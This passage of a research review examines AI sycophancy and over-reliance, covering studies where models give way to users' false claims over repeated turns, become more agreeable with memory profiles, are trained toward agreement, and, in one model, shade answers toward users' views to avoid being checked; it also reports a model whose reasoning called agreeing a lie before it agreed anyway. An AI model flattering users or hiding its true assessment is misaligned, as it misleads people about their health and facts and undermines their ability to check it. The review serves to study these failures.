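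People miss many errors even when they check. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect when people ask about life choices, creative decisions or ethical questions, which have no clear standard of correctness. Answers can also be partly right. If the assistant says that the supplement works and the woman then sleeps badly, she can blame the coffee she had at four. No single night will clearly show that the assistant was wrong, so algorithm aversion is unlikely to protect her.

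### What people learn from repeated use

Biswas and colleagues studied how people's trust in an AI changes as they see it succeed and fail. In their study, 240 US adults judged grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, with what appeared to be the same AI assistant for all three tasks. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and in each round participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

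To work out how far each rating should move, the researchers had also asked people what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. This gives a measure of how firmly they held their starting belief. If S is that firmness, expressed as a number of imaginary past answers, and p is the starting belief, then after c right answers and f wrong ones

belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

On average, people changed their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. They also carried trust from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues regard a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict because good work on one task can be a sign of a good system. In this experiment, though, the AI's record on pictures was a very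 poor guide to its performance on grammar. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were a stronger predictor of whether they let it answer than their confidence in themselves was. An assistant could therefore earn trust on tasks that people can check, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and keep some of that trust when they ask about something harder to check, such as a supplement.

In August 2026 the same researchers reanalysed the 7,200 rounds in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that the average had hidden two patterns. In 67.3% of rounds the rating did not change. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as the formula required, compared with 49% across all rounds. The higher figure leaves out the rounds in which people might have learned but didn't, so it doesn't mean that they learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Still, the typical participant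 usually left the rating where it was and occasionally made a proper correction, rather than making a small adjustment every time.

People were more likely to change their rating of the AI after a surprising result. For equally surprising results, they changed it less often when they already thought highly of the AI, and somewhat less often after the AI was right than after it was wrong. This difference between right and wrong answers weakly suggests algorithm aversion, but it could also arise because a rating near 100 has little room to rise. Some participants never changed a rating in all 30 rounds, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. For everyone else, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

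An unchanged rating doesn't prove that a person's belief stayed the same, since people may round their answers, tire of moving a slider or ignore small shifts in what they think. The study also provides little evidence about how the ratings affect behaviour. Ratings changed at nearly the same rate in rounds that people answered themselves (33%) and rounds they gave to the AI (30%). Biswas and colleagues did not test whether people whose ratings stay the same also keep relying on the AI.

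These participants saw the correct answer every time without having to check. Outside the laboratory, a correction affects trust only if the user checks the answer and the result changes her mind. If only a third of corrections have any effect on trust, a user who checks 10 of 100 answers and finds two errors will probably revise her trust once or not at all. This estimate may be too low for someone who trusts the assistant highly, since an error would surprise her more. Even so, beliefs that rarely change could weaken both sides of the loop, because they would also slow the growth of trust when the assistant agrees.

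Surveys of professionals suggest that heavy use and checking can go together. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software practitioners about their use of language models. Many said they turned to the models before documentation or colleagues but still verified the output. People may overstate how carefully they work, though. Programmers can also test code by running it, while someone who asks a model about sleep can't test the answer that way and might skip the colleague or reference book that would have served as a check.

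Neither the experiment nor the survey tracked how often the same people check over weeks or months. Incident reports cover a longer period but don't show whether people check less over time. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted a case as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025. Their share of all incidents did not rise comparably, so wider use of AI could explain the increase even if no one became less careful.

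### Getting people to check

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that competes for users has little reason to add them.

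Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six reported no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies had people make the decision in several steps, typically giving their own answer before seeing the advice. This design may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary chats, where users see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question.

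Deciding first could backfire with a sycophantic assistant. If the supplement user types "I think I should double the dose, what do you say?", she has shown it which answer to agree with, and its agreement will then raise her trust. She would do better to write her decision on paper and ask a neutral question. Deciding first also adds no outside information, so she may think hard, reach the wrong answer and get the same answer from the assistant.

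Other remedies try to make the evidence easier to notice. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing people a running summary of how often the AI has been right, which might persuade them when a single correction does not. Somebody has to know which answers were right, so this is feasible for grammar but not for most personal advice. Warnings about uncertainty can also affect reliance, though Ibrahim and colleagues caution that language models do not yet express their uncertainty reliably.

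Users can spend less time checking if they look up only every tenth answer, however plausible it seems. This also avoids the bias that comes from checking only surprising answers. If an assistant is wrong 20% of the time, twenty such checks have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. But at ten minutes each, they would take more than three hours, which is a lot to ask of someone who turned to the assistant to save time.

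### From autopilots to agreeable assistants

The flight simulator resembles some uses of AI more than others. A person who accepts a long run of code suggestions while thinking about something else is much like the participants who had to steer and manage fuel. The supplement user, however, reads each reply closely because she asked for it and it is about her own body. If she fails to check an answer, it may be because she likes it. Inattention is probably not the main reason, since complacency disappeared in the simulator when people had only one thing to watch.

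The user's checks are also less independent than a pilot's. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can look at a separate instrument, but a user who compares an agreeable answer with her own opinion will find that they match whether or not the answer is right. Asking the assistant if it is sure may not help either, because a sycophantic assistant may respond to her doubt instead of the evidence.

Even a proper check may settle little. The number of errors that a user discovers is the product of three quantities:

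errors discovered = errors made × share of answers checked × share of errors that a check reveals

The earlier example assumed that every check reveals the truth. Suppose instead that research on the supplement is so limited that checking a wrong answer exposes the error only one time in five. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a user checks half of them, she will find about 2 errors, as many as someone who checks a tenth with perfect information. If she then cuts her checking to a tenth, the average falls from 2 to 0.4. The proportional fall is the same as before, but she loses 1.6 corrections instead of 8. Reduced checking therefore probably does the most damage on factual matters, where checks would have worked. On questions without a clear answer, even a user who checks diligently can continue to overtrust the assistant, because she finds too few errors to correct her trust.

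The source of trust may matter too. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a machine's performance, on how it works, and on its purpose, which includes whether it seems to share the user's values. Drawing on research about close relationships, they argue that trust based on motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. People trust an autopilot mainly because it flies well, so a serious failure undermines their reason for trusting it. If the supplement user trusts her assistant because it seems to be on her side, she might still trust it after catching a factual mistake.

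## How assistants come to agree with their users

An assistant can become more agreeable during a single conversation, over weeks as it builds a record of its user, and from one version to the next as the company retrains it.

### Giving way during a conversation

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, so anything the user has typed can influence the answer. If the supplement user has insisted ten times that the supplement works, the next reply continues a transcript that repeats that claim.

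Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how repetition alone affects whether models agree with false claims. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, they wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and put each one to seven models 50 times in a row. The models affirmed the falsehood in between 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (ChatGPT 3.5) of their responses. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the statements at the first attempt and 18 by the fiftieth. In some conversations it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

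The researchers then showed each model its own false answers in a new conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), four of the seven models corrected every one, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false answers. For most of the models, the earlier conversation seems to have caused much of the error, and starting a new chat would have helped. A new chat helps less when the assistant remembers old ones.

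Those models are old now, and repeating one sentence is a weak way to argue. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under more realistic pressure. A second language model played a user who was confidently wrong and answered each reply with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual premise, and the other half contained a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the premise as a general truth, without conditions.

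| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the false-premise columns include two to eight questions that it got wrong before any pressure began. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have helped its own score, though a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample.

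These figures look far worse than the Arizona ones partly because Tang and colleagues counted conversations in which the model gave way at least once, while Rodriguez and colleagues counted individual responses. A model with a 4% chance of giving way at each turn would do so at least once in 64% of 25-turn conversations (1 − 0.96²⁵). One of the topics was how traffic lights detect cars, which few people would argue about for 25 turns. But someone who asks about her sleep every few days could pass 25 turns within months if her assistant keeps all her questions in one conversation. She might also change her mind, which the simulated user was not allowed to do.

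When models gave way, their written reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed in models whose reasoning they could read. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted it. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening, which followed in 44.3% of the turns that used one. The supplement user could make such an appeal unintentionally by saying she is relieved to have found something that helps.

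What she says about the answer also affects whether the assistant agrees with her. Earlier tests usually combined an objection ("I think you are wrong") with a rival answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two, and for short factual questions the rival answer had almost all of the effect. This gives the supplement user another reason to keep her questions neutral.

An assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user objects. SycEval, a 2025 test of three older models on mathematics and medicine, found sycophancy in 58.19% of interactions, as Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. According to a summary from the United Nations University, that figure includes 43.52% in which the model moved to a right answer and 14.66% in which it moved to a wrong one. This split does not show that the models could tell good objections from bad ones, because a model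 that accepted every objection would also make more corrections than mistakes if most of its first answers were wrong. Objections that cited a source led to the most changes from right to wrong, so a link to a supplement maker's website might persuade an assistant more than it should.

### What the assistant remembers

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether giving a model information about a user makes it more agreeable. Thirty-eight US college students used a study chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong. The models answered with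 no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
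| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it summarized. It came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the facts about the student. Some of the effect of the conversation histories also had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated artificial conversations of the same length made Gemini 9 points more agreeable and Llama 15 points more agreeable, so little of Gemini's 12-point rise with real conversations came from information about the student.

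Jain and colleagues tested separately whether models mirror a user's political views. They asked two models to explain one policy the government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their politics. The history made no significant difference on average, but when a model correctly inferred a student's views, the match rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

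Mirroring of this kind is not necessarily sycophantic, since the model may describe each policy accurately, but it could still affect polarization. If a liberal and a conservative both ask about immigration and each hears about a policy their own side likes, they learn different things even if both answers are accurate.

A larger test found a smaller effect of memory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement, cases where a model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the message raised that rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of the wrong user made little difference.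 When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total rise shrank to 2.4 points.

The gap between 7 points and 45 is probably due as much to differences in the questions as to differences in the models. Jain's dilemmas were all about the user's own conduct, where a flattering answer is easy to give and hard to refute, while Bhattacharjee's messages also included factual claims. Both studies suggest that memory usually increases agreement, and that its effect depends heavily on how the company builds the feature.

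A constant rise in agreement can influence a user, but this link strengthens the feedback loop only if the assistant agrees more as the user becomes more certain. Neither study followed users whose beliefs were changing, so the closest evidence is a comparison in Bhattacharjee's data. With no user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. If the supplement user becomes less willing to hear doubts as her confidence grows, the assistant will probably raise fewer of them. People whose beliefs are already hardest to change may therefore get the least correction.

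### Training on what people prefer

Companies train assistants partly on human preferences, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two or more answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. The standard formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

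The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and the assistant learns to agree even though nobody asked it to.

In an influential 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several production assistants and traced it partly to human preferences that reward agreement. In one test, they generated many candidate answers and used the reward model for Claude 2 to select the best. Selecting from more candidates increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, presumably because the reward model scored other qualities too. The selected answers were less truthful than those selected when the researchers prompted the reward model to favour truthful answers.

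Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked how strongly people prefer agreement, using three public collections of human choices.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

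Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was justified, because it was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that human feedback trains models to flatter.

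A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training amplifies it. A 59% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36. In the usual mathematical treatment, training raises the score while a penalty of weight w holds the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, and the best solution is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference / w)

Suppose an assistant starts by choosing the agreeable answer half the time. With w = 1, it ends up choosing it 59% of the time, the same rate as the people it learned from. With w = 0.2 the rate rises to 86%, and with w = 0.1 to 97%. These weights are invented, and real reward models also score accuracy and clarity, which often count against undeserved agreement. But the calculation shows why an assistant can be much more agreeable than its raters wanted. It also supports Bhattacharjee and colleagues' worry that even if people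 reward agreement for good reasons, the model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

Companies also use language models as judges in training, which can introduce the same bias even if no human prefers it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that emphasized either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favor a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favor its opposite. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing when training ended. However, the researchers had picked 20 values likely to show the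 effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and validated doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. As Cheng and Reshidi (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the company blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

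OpenAI said it had used the ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It later said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

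Users usually give a thumbs-up based on how an answer felt when they read it. The supplement user can rate a reassuring answer within seconds, weeks before she could know whether the advice helped. A company that trains on these ratings will therefore reward reassurance more reliably than good advice. The episode also shows a limit on this process, since users complained once the flattery became obvious enough. An update that raised agreement by a tenth as much might have scored just as well in the early trial without drawing any complaints.

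### Agreeing to avoid being checked

Even a company that never rewards agreement might profit from it. Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. The user does not know whether it is that reliable. She judges each answer by how likely it is to have come from an assistant as good as advertised, and she sometimes checks the answer.

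Suppose a user thinks that a supplement adds 20 minutes of sleep, give or take 10, and the assistant finds evidence pointing to zero. An assistant as good as advertised would put 97% of the weight on that evidence and answer about 1 minute. The actual assistant knows less about supplements, so it should put only 30% of the weight on its evidence, and its honest answer is 14 minutes. In this model, a weak assistant's honest answers stay close to what the user already thought, so to look better than it is, the assistant must exaggerate how far its answer is from the user's.

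| How the user checks | Most profitable answer |
|---|---|
| Never | 9 minutes |
| A quarter of answers, at random | 13 minutes |
| Rarely if the answer is close to her view, up to a quarter if it surprises her | Between 14 and 20 minutes |

Random checks reduce the exaggeration but never remove it. When the user mainly checks surprising answers, the incentive to exaggerate can reverse. A check hurts a weak assistant on average, even an honest one, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The user checks answers close to her own view less often, so the company does best by moving the assistant's answers toward her own view of 20 minutes. With these numbers, about 85% of the assistant's answers would be sycophantic, and the rest, which are furthest from her view, would be exaggerated.

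*Media Bias and Reputation* predicted that sources would lean toward their audience's views even if the audience checked all reports equally. That prediction depends on the reports being yes-or-no, because agreeing with the audience then makes a source look better. When the answer is an estimate, a good source gives answers further from what the audience expects, so agreement makes a source look uninformed.

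Cheng and Reshidi's model makes several predictions:

- Sycophancy spreads as the company advertises greater reliability, because each check then does more damage to a weak assistant's reputation.
- It fades on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, and also where it knows almost nothing, since it must then exaggerate to seem informed at all.
- At high advertised reliability, it is more severe on topics where the assistant's evidence is weaker relative to what the user already knows.
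- Removing rewards for agreement from training does not remove the incentive.

Trust reduces checking, but in the model, less checking does not necessarily strengthen the incentive to agree. If the supplement user checked every kind of answer less often, the incentive would eventually favor exaggeration again. The incentive favors agreement when she stops checking the answers she likes but keeps checking those she doesn't.

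Cheng and Reshidi do not test this theory on real companies. It assumes that the company chooses how the assistant will distort its answers, that the user knows this policy, and that checking an answer reveals the exact truth. The last assumption matters least, because less informative checks would weaken the incentive without removing it. It seems unlikely that any company calculates its best distortion this way. But training could produce something similar by accident if users mostly check answers that surprise them and give bad ratings when they find errors.

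### What users approve of

People like agreeable assistants, which gives companies another, simpler reason to build them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to judge claims on their merits, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the baseline had no special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

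| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after a user pushes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within each are meaningful. All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how well they kept to correct answers under pressure. The objective version was the most accurate under pressure and the least popular. People gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. It may have been rated lower because it sounded colder, since its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions to improve emails,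 and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

Neither agreeable version scored significantly better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, so more agreement may not have been able to raise approval further. If that holds more widely, a company that follows user approval has a reason to avoid building a blunt assistant, but little reason to make a typical one more agreeable. The feedback loop through training would then level off near assistants' current level of agreement. Small differences in approval could still matter to a company with millions of users, and an experiment with about 50 people per version could easily miss them.

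### Training against agreement

Developers can reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues, cited in *Not One Belief*, found that further training on simple artificial examples made models less sycophantic. In the accuracy-approval experiment, a written instruction alone raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that models are not rewarded for agreeing when the user needs correcting. Some companies also publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, whose 2025 version told the company's assistants to help users rather than flatter them or always agree.

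Models differ widely, which suggests that these choices matter. In Bhattacharjee's test, the rate of inappropriate agreement with no information about the user ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it a memory profile, although the model had agreed in 41% of the dilemmas without one.

A model that scores well on a single message may still give way in a longer conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of the commercial models that Tang and colleagues tested, gave way on 65% of false premises within 25 turns. Developers' aims can also conflict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that wants a warm assistant may have to train against sycophancy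 just to keep it from increasing.

Memory may be easier to fix, since the company decides what to store and when to use it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. The supplement user's assistant needs to remember which medicines she takes, because they could interact with a larger dose, but it doesn't need to remember that she thinks the supplement works.

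## Mathematical models of one user and one agreeable assistant

When an assistant's answers follow a user's opinion and her opinion follows its answers, it is hard to predict where the two will end up. Several research groups have therefore modeled the process mathematically and simulated thousands of conversations. Most want to explain delusional spirals, in which a user's confidence in a false belief rises over one or more conversations with an assistant. Many later models build on the one in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

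### One round of conversation

The model concerns a single yes-or-no fact. Suppose the supplement does nothing, and a new user starts out 50% sure that it works. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her belief. If she is 60% sure that the supplement works, she says so 60% of the time and says the opposite 40% of the time.
2. The assistant privately looks up two findings. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
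3. The assistant reports one finding. An impartial reply is an honest report of either finding, picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever report would most raise the user's belief in the opinion she just stated, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. In the basic version, the user doesn't know about π and assumes every reply is impartial.

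Suppose the user opens with "I think it works", and the assistant finds a trial that showed no benefit and a survey in which customers slept better. An impartial assistant is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the survey or falsely claims that the trial showed a benefit. The user treats any favourable report as 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't (0.6/0.4), so her belief that it works rises from 50% to 60%. An unfavourable report would have lowered it to 40%. She is now more likely to say that the supplement works, and another favourable report would raise her belief to 69%. After hearing twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, she is 99.2% sure that the supplement works, although it doesn't.

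Chandra and colleagues say a catastrophic spiral occurs if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare at π = 0, but even at π = 0.1 they were significantly more common than with an impartial assistant. They happened half the time at π = 1, where the user only hears her own opinion repeated and is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model for 50 rounds and got rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

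Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so the risk can also be calculated directly for a conversation with no time limit. At low values of π, the 100-round limit makes the risk somewhat smaller than in an unlimited conversation.

| Sycophancy rate π | Chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
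| 1 | 50% |

### Why agreement does more harm than random error

A sycophantic assistant in this model often says false things, so Chandra and colleagues tested whether the falsehoods alone could explain the spirals. They simulated an assistant that, with probability π, reports a random finding regardless of what the user thinks. This assistant also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every π above 0.

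The reason is easiest to see from the chance that the next report favours the falsehood. With π = 0.5, it is:

| User's belief in the falsehood | Impartial assistant | Randomly wrong assistant | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| 90% | 40% | 45% | 65% |

An undecided user hears equally bad information from the two faulty assistants. But the random assistant's errors don't depend on her opinion, so its honest replies tend to bring her back to the truth. The sycophantic assistant's errors become more frequent as she becomes more convinced. Once her belief in the falsehood passes 60%, its next report is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. With no time limit, 31% of users would spiral with this assistant and 9% with the randomly wrong one.

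The general formula for this tipping point is

tipping belief = 0.4 + 0.1/π

At π = 0.8 the tipping point is 52.5%, barely above where the user started. At π = 0.2 it is 90%, and at π = 1/6 it reaches 100%. Below that rate no belief is past the tipping point, so sycophancy slows the user's return to the truth but doesn't make the false belief self-sustaining. This is much like a loop gain below 1, where a push is amplified but eventually dies out. The extra spirals at π = 0.1 are runs of bad luck that the low rate of sycophancy has prolonged.

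A user's starting belief therefore strongly affects the outcome. At π = 0.5, someone who begins 69% sure of the falsehood has a 64% chance of spiralling, compared with 9% for someone who begins 31% sure. Sycophancy also makes people who lean toward the truth more confident, as the top row of the table shows. In ten conversations that Chandra and colleagues plotted at π = 0.8, every user began at 50%, but some quickly became nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood. Identical users can thus polarize without anyone intending it, since the assistant in this model is designed only to please the user in the current round.

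### True statements that mislead

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first prevents the assistant from making anything up, so a sycophantic reply has to be the true finding that best supports what the user just said.

If the user says the supplement works, she will hear a favourable finding unless both findings are unfavourable, a chance of 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she says it doesn't work, she will hear a favourable finding only when both are favourable, a chance of 16%. The average is 40% for an undecided user, the same as with an impartial assistant, but higher for a user who already believes in the supplement.

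This remedy reduced catastrophic spirals but did not eliminate them, and their rate was still significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. In a conversation without a time limit, a fully sycophantic but truthful assistant would mislead about 15% of users, compared with 50% for one that can lie. With the remedy, false beliefs become self-sustaining only when π is above about 0.42.

The improvement depends heavily on the assistant having just two findings to choose from. With ten, it could find a favourable one more than 99% of the time and would rarely need to lie. An assistant that can search the web for sleep studies, customer reviews and forum posts has far more than ten. Citing real sources may therefore protect users less in practice than in the simulation.

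### A user who suspects sycophancy

The second remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but doesn't know π. She starts by thinking every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about the supplement and the assistant.

Suppose for simplicity that she knew π was 0.5. If she says the supplement works and the assistant agrees, she should use a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, because the assistant would have agreed 80% of the time if the supplement works and 70% if it doesn't. The naive user would have used 1.5. If the assistant disagrees, the reply must have been impartial, so it keeps its full weight of 1.5. She therefore learns more from disagreement than from agreement, whereas a cruder user might subtract some expected flattery from every answer.

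Informed users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than naive ones, but their risk was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell once π reached about 0.6. A very sycophantic assistant agrees so often that the user soon notices and stops counting its answers as evidence. Her belief ends up near 50%, so she avoids a spiral but learns nothing about the supplement. A moderately sycophantic assistant is more dangerous to her because enough of its replies are informative that she keeps treating them as evidence.

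When the remedies were combined, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals among informed users than the lying one, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. The truthful sycophant's spiral rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. Informed users also had more trouble with random errors than with sycophancy once π reached 0.8, since random errors are unrelated to anything the user said.

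All these risks are small, however. Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of informed users spiralled within 50 rounds at any π. Under Bayes' rule, a user who starts at 50% and has the right model of how the assistant behaves has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over all the values of π she thought equally likely. The "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title also include the naive user, who can have a 50% risk because she reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

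Real people may benefit less from a warning than the model's informed user, because they are unlikely to apply the right discount to every reply for 100 rounds, as she does. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people who noticed the sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

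### More confidence without more truth

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, assumes a milder kind of sycophancy. Their assistant takes the user's hypothesis as true and produces examples of what one would expect to see if it were, rather than looking for the most pleasing report. When a believer asks about the supplement, the assistant describes typical nights of people for whom a supplement works, including a few bad ones.

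The user picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to how strongly she believes it, and the assistant draws data from p(data | h*). Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked, the data follow exactly the pattern her existing beliefs predict, so they cannot move her belief up or down on average. The same is true of honest evidence, but the truth determines which way honest evidence actually moves a belief, and it plays no part in this calculation. Each user still becomes more certain, because she keeps receiving examples that fit what she said. If 100 people who are each 70% sure that the supplement works talk to this assistant for long enough, about 70 will become certain that it works and 30 certain that it doesn't, whether or not it does. Their average belief stays at 70%. With an impartial source, all 100 would gradually move toward whichever hypothesis best predicts the data.

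Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule here was that all three numbers are even, though people tend to guess something like "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that fitted the rule. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

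| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
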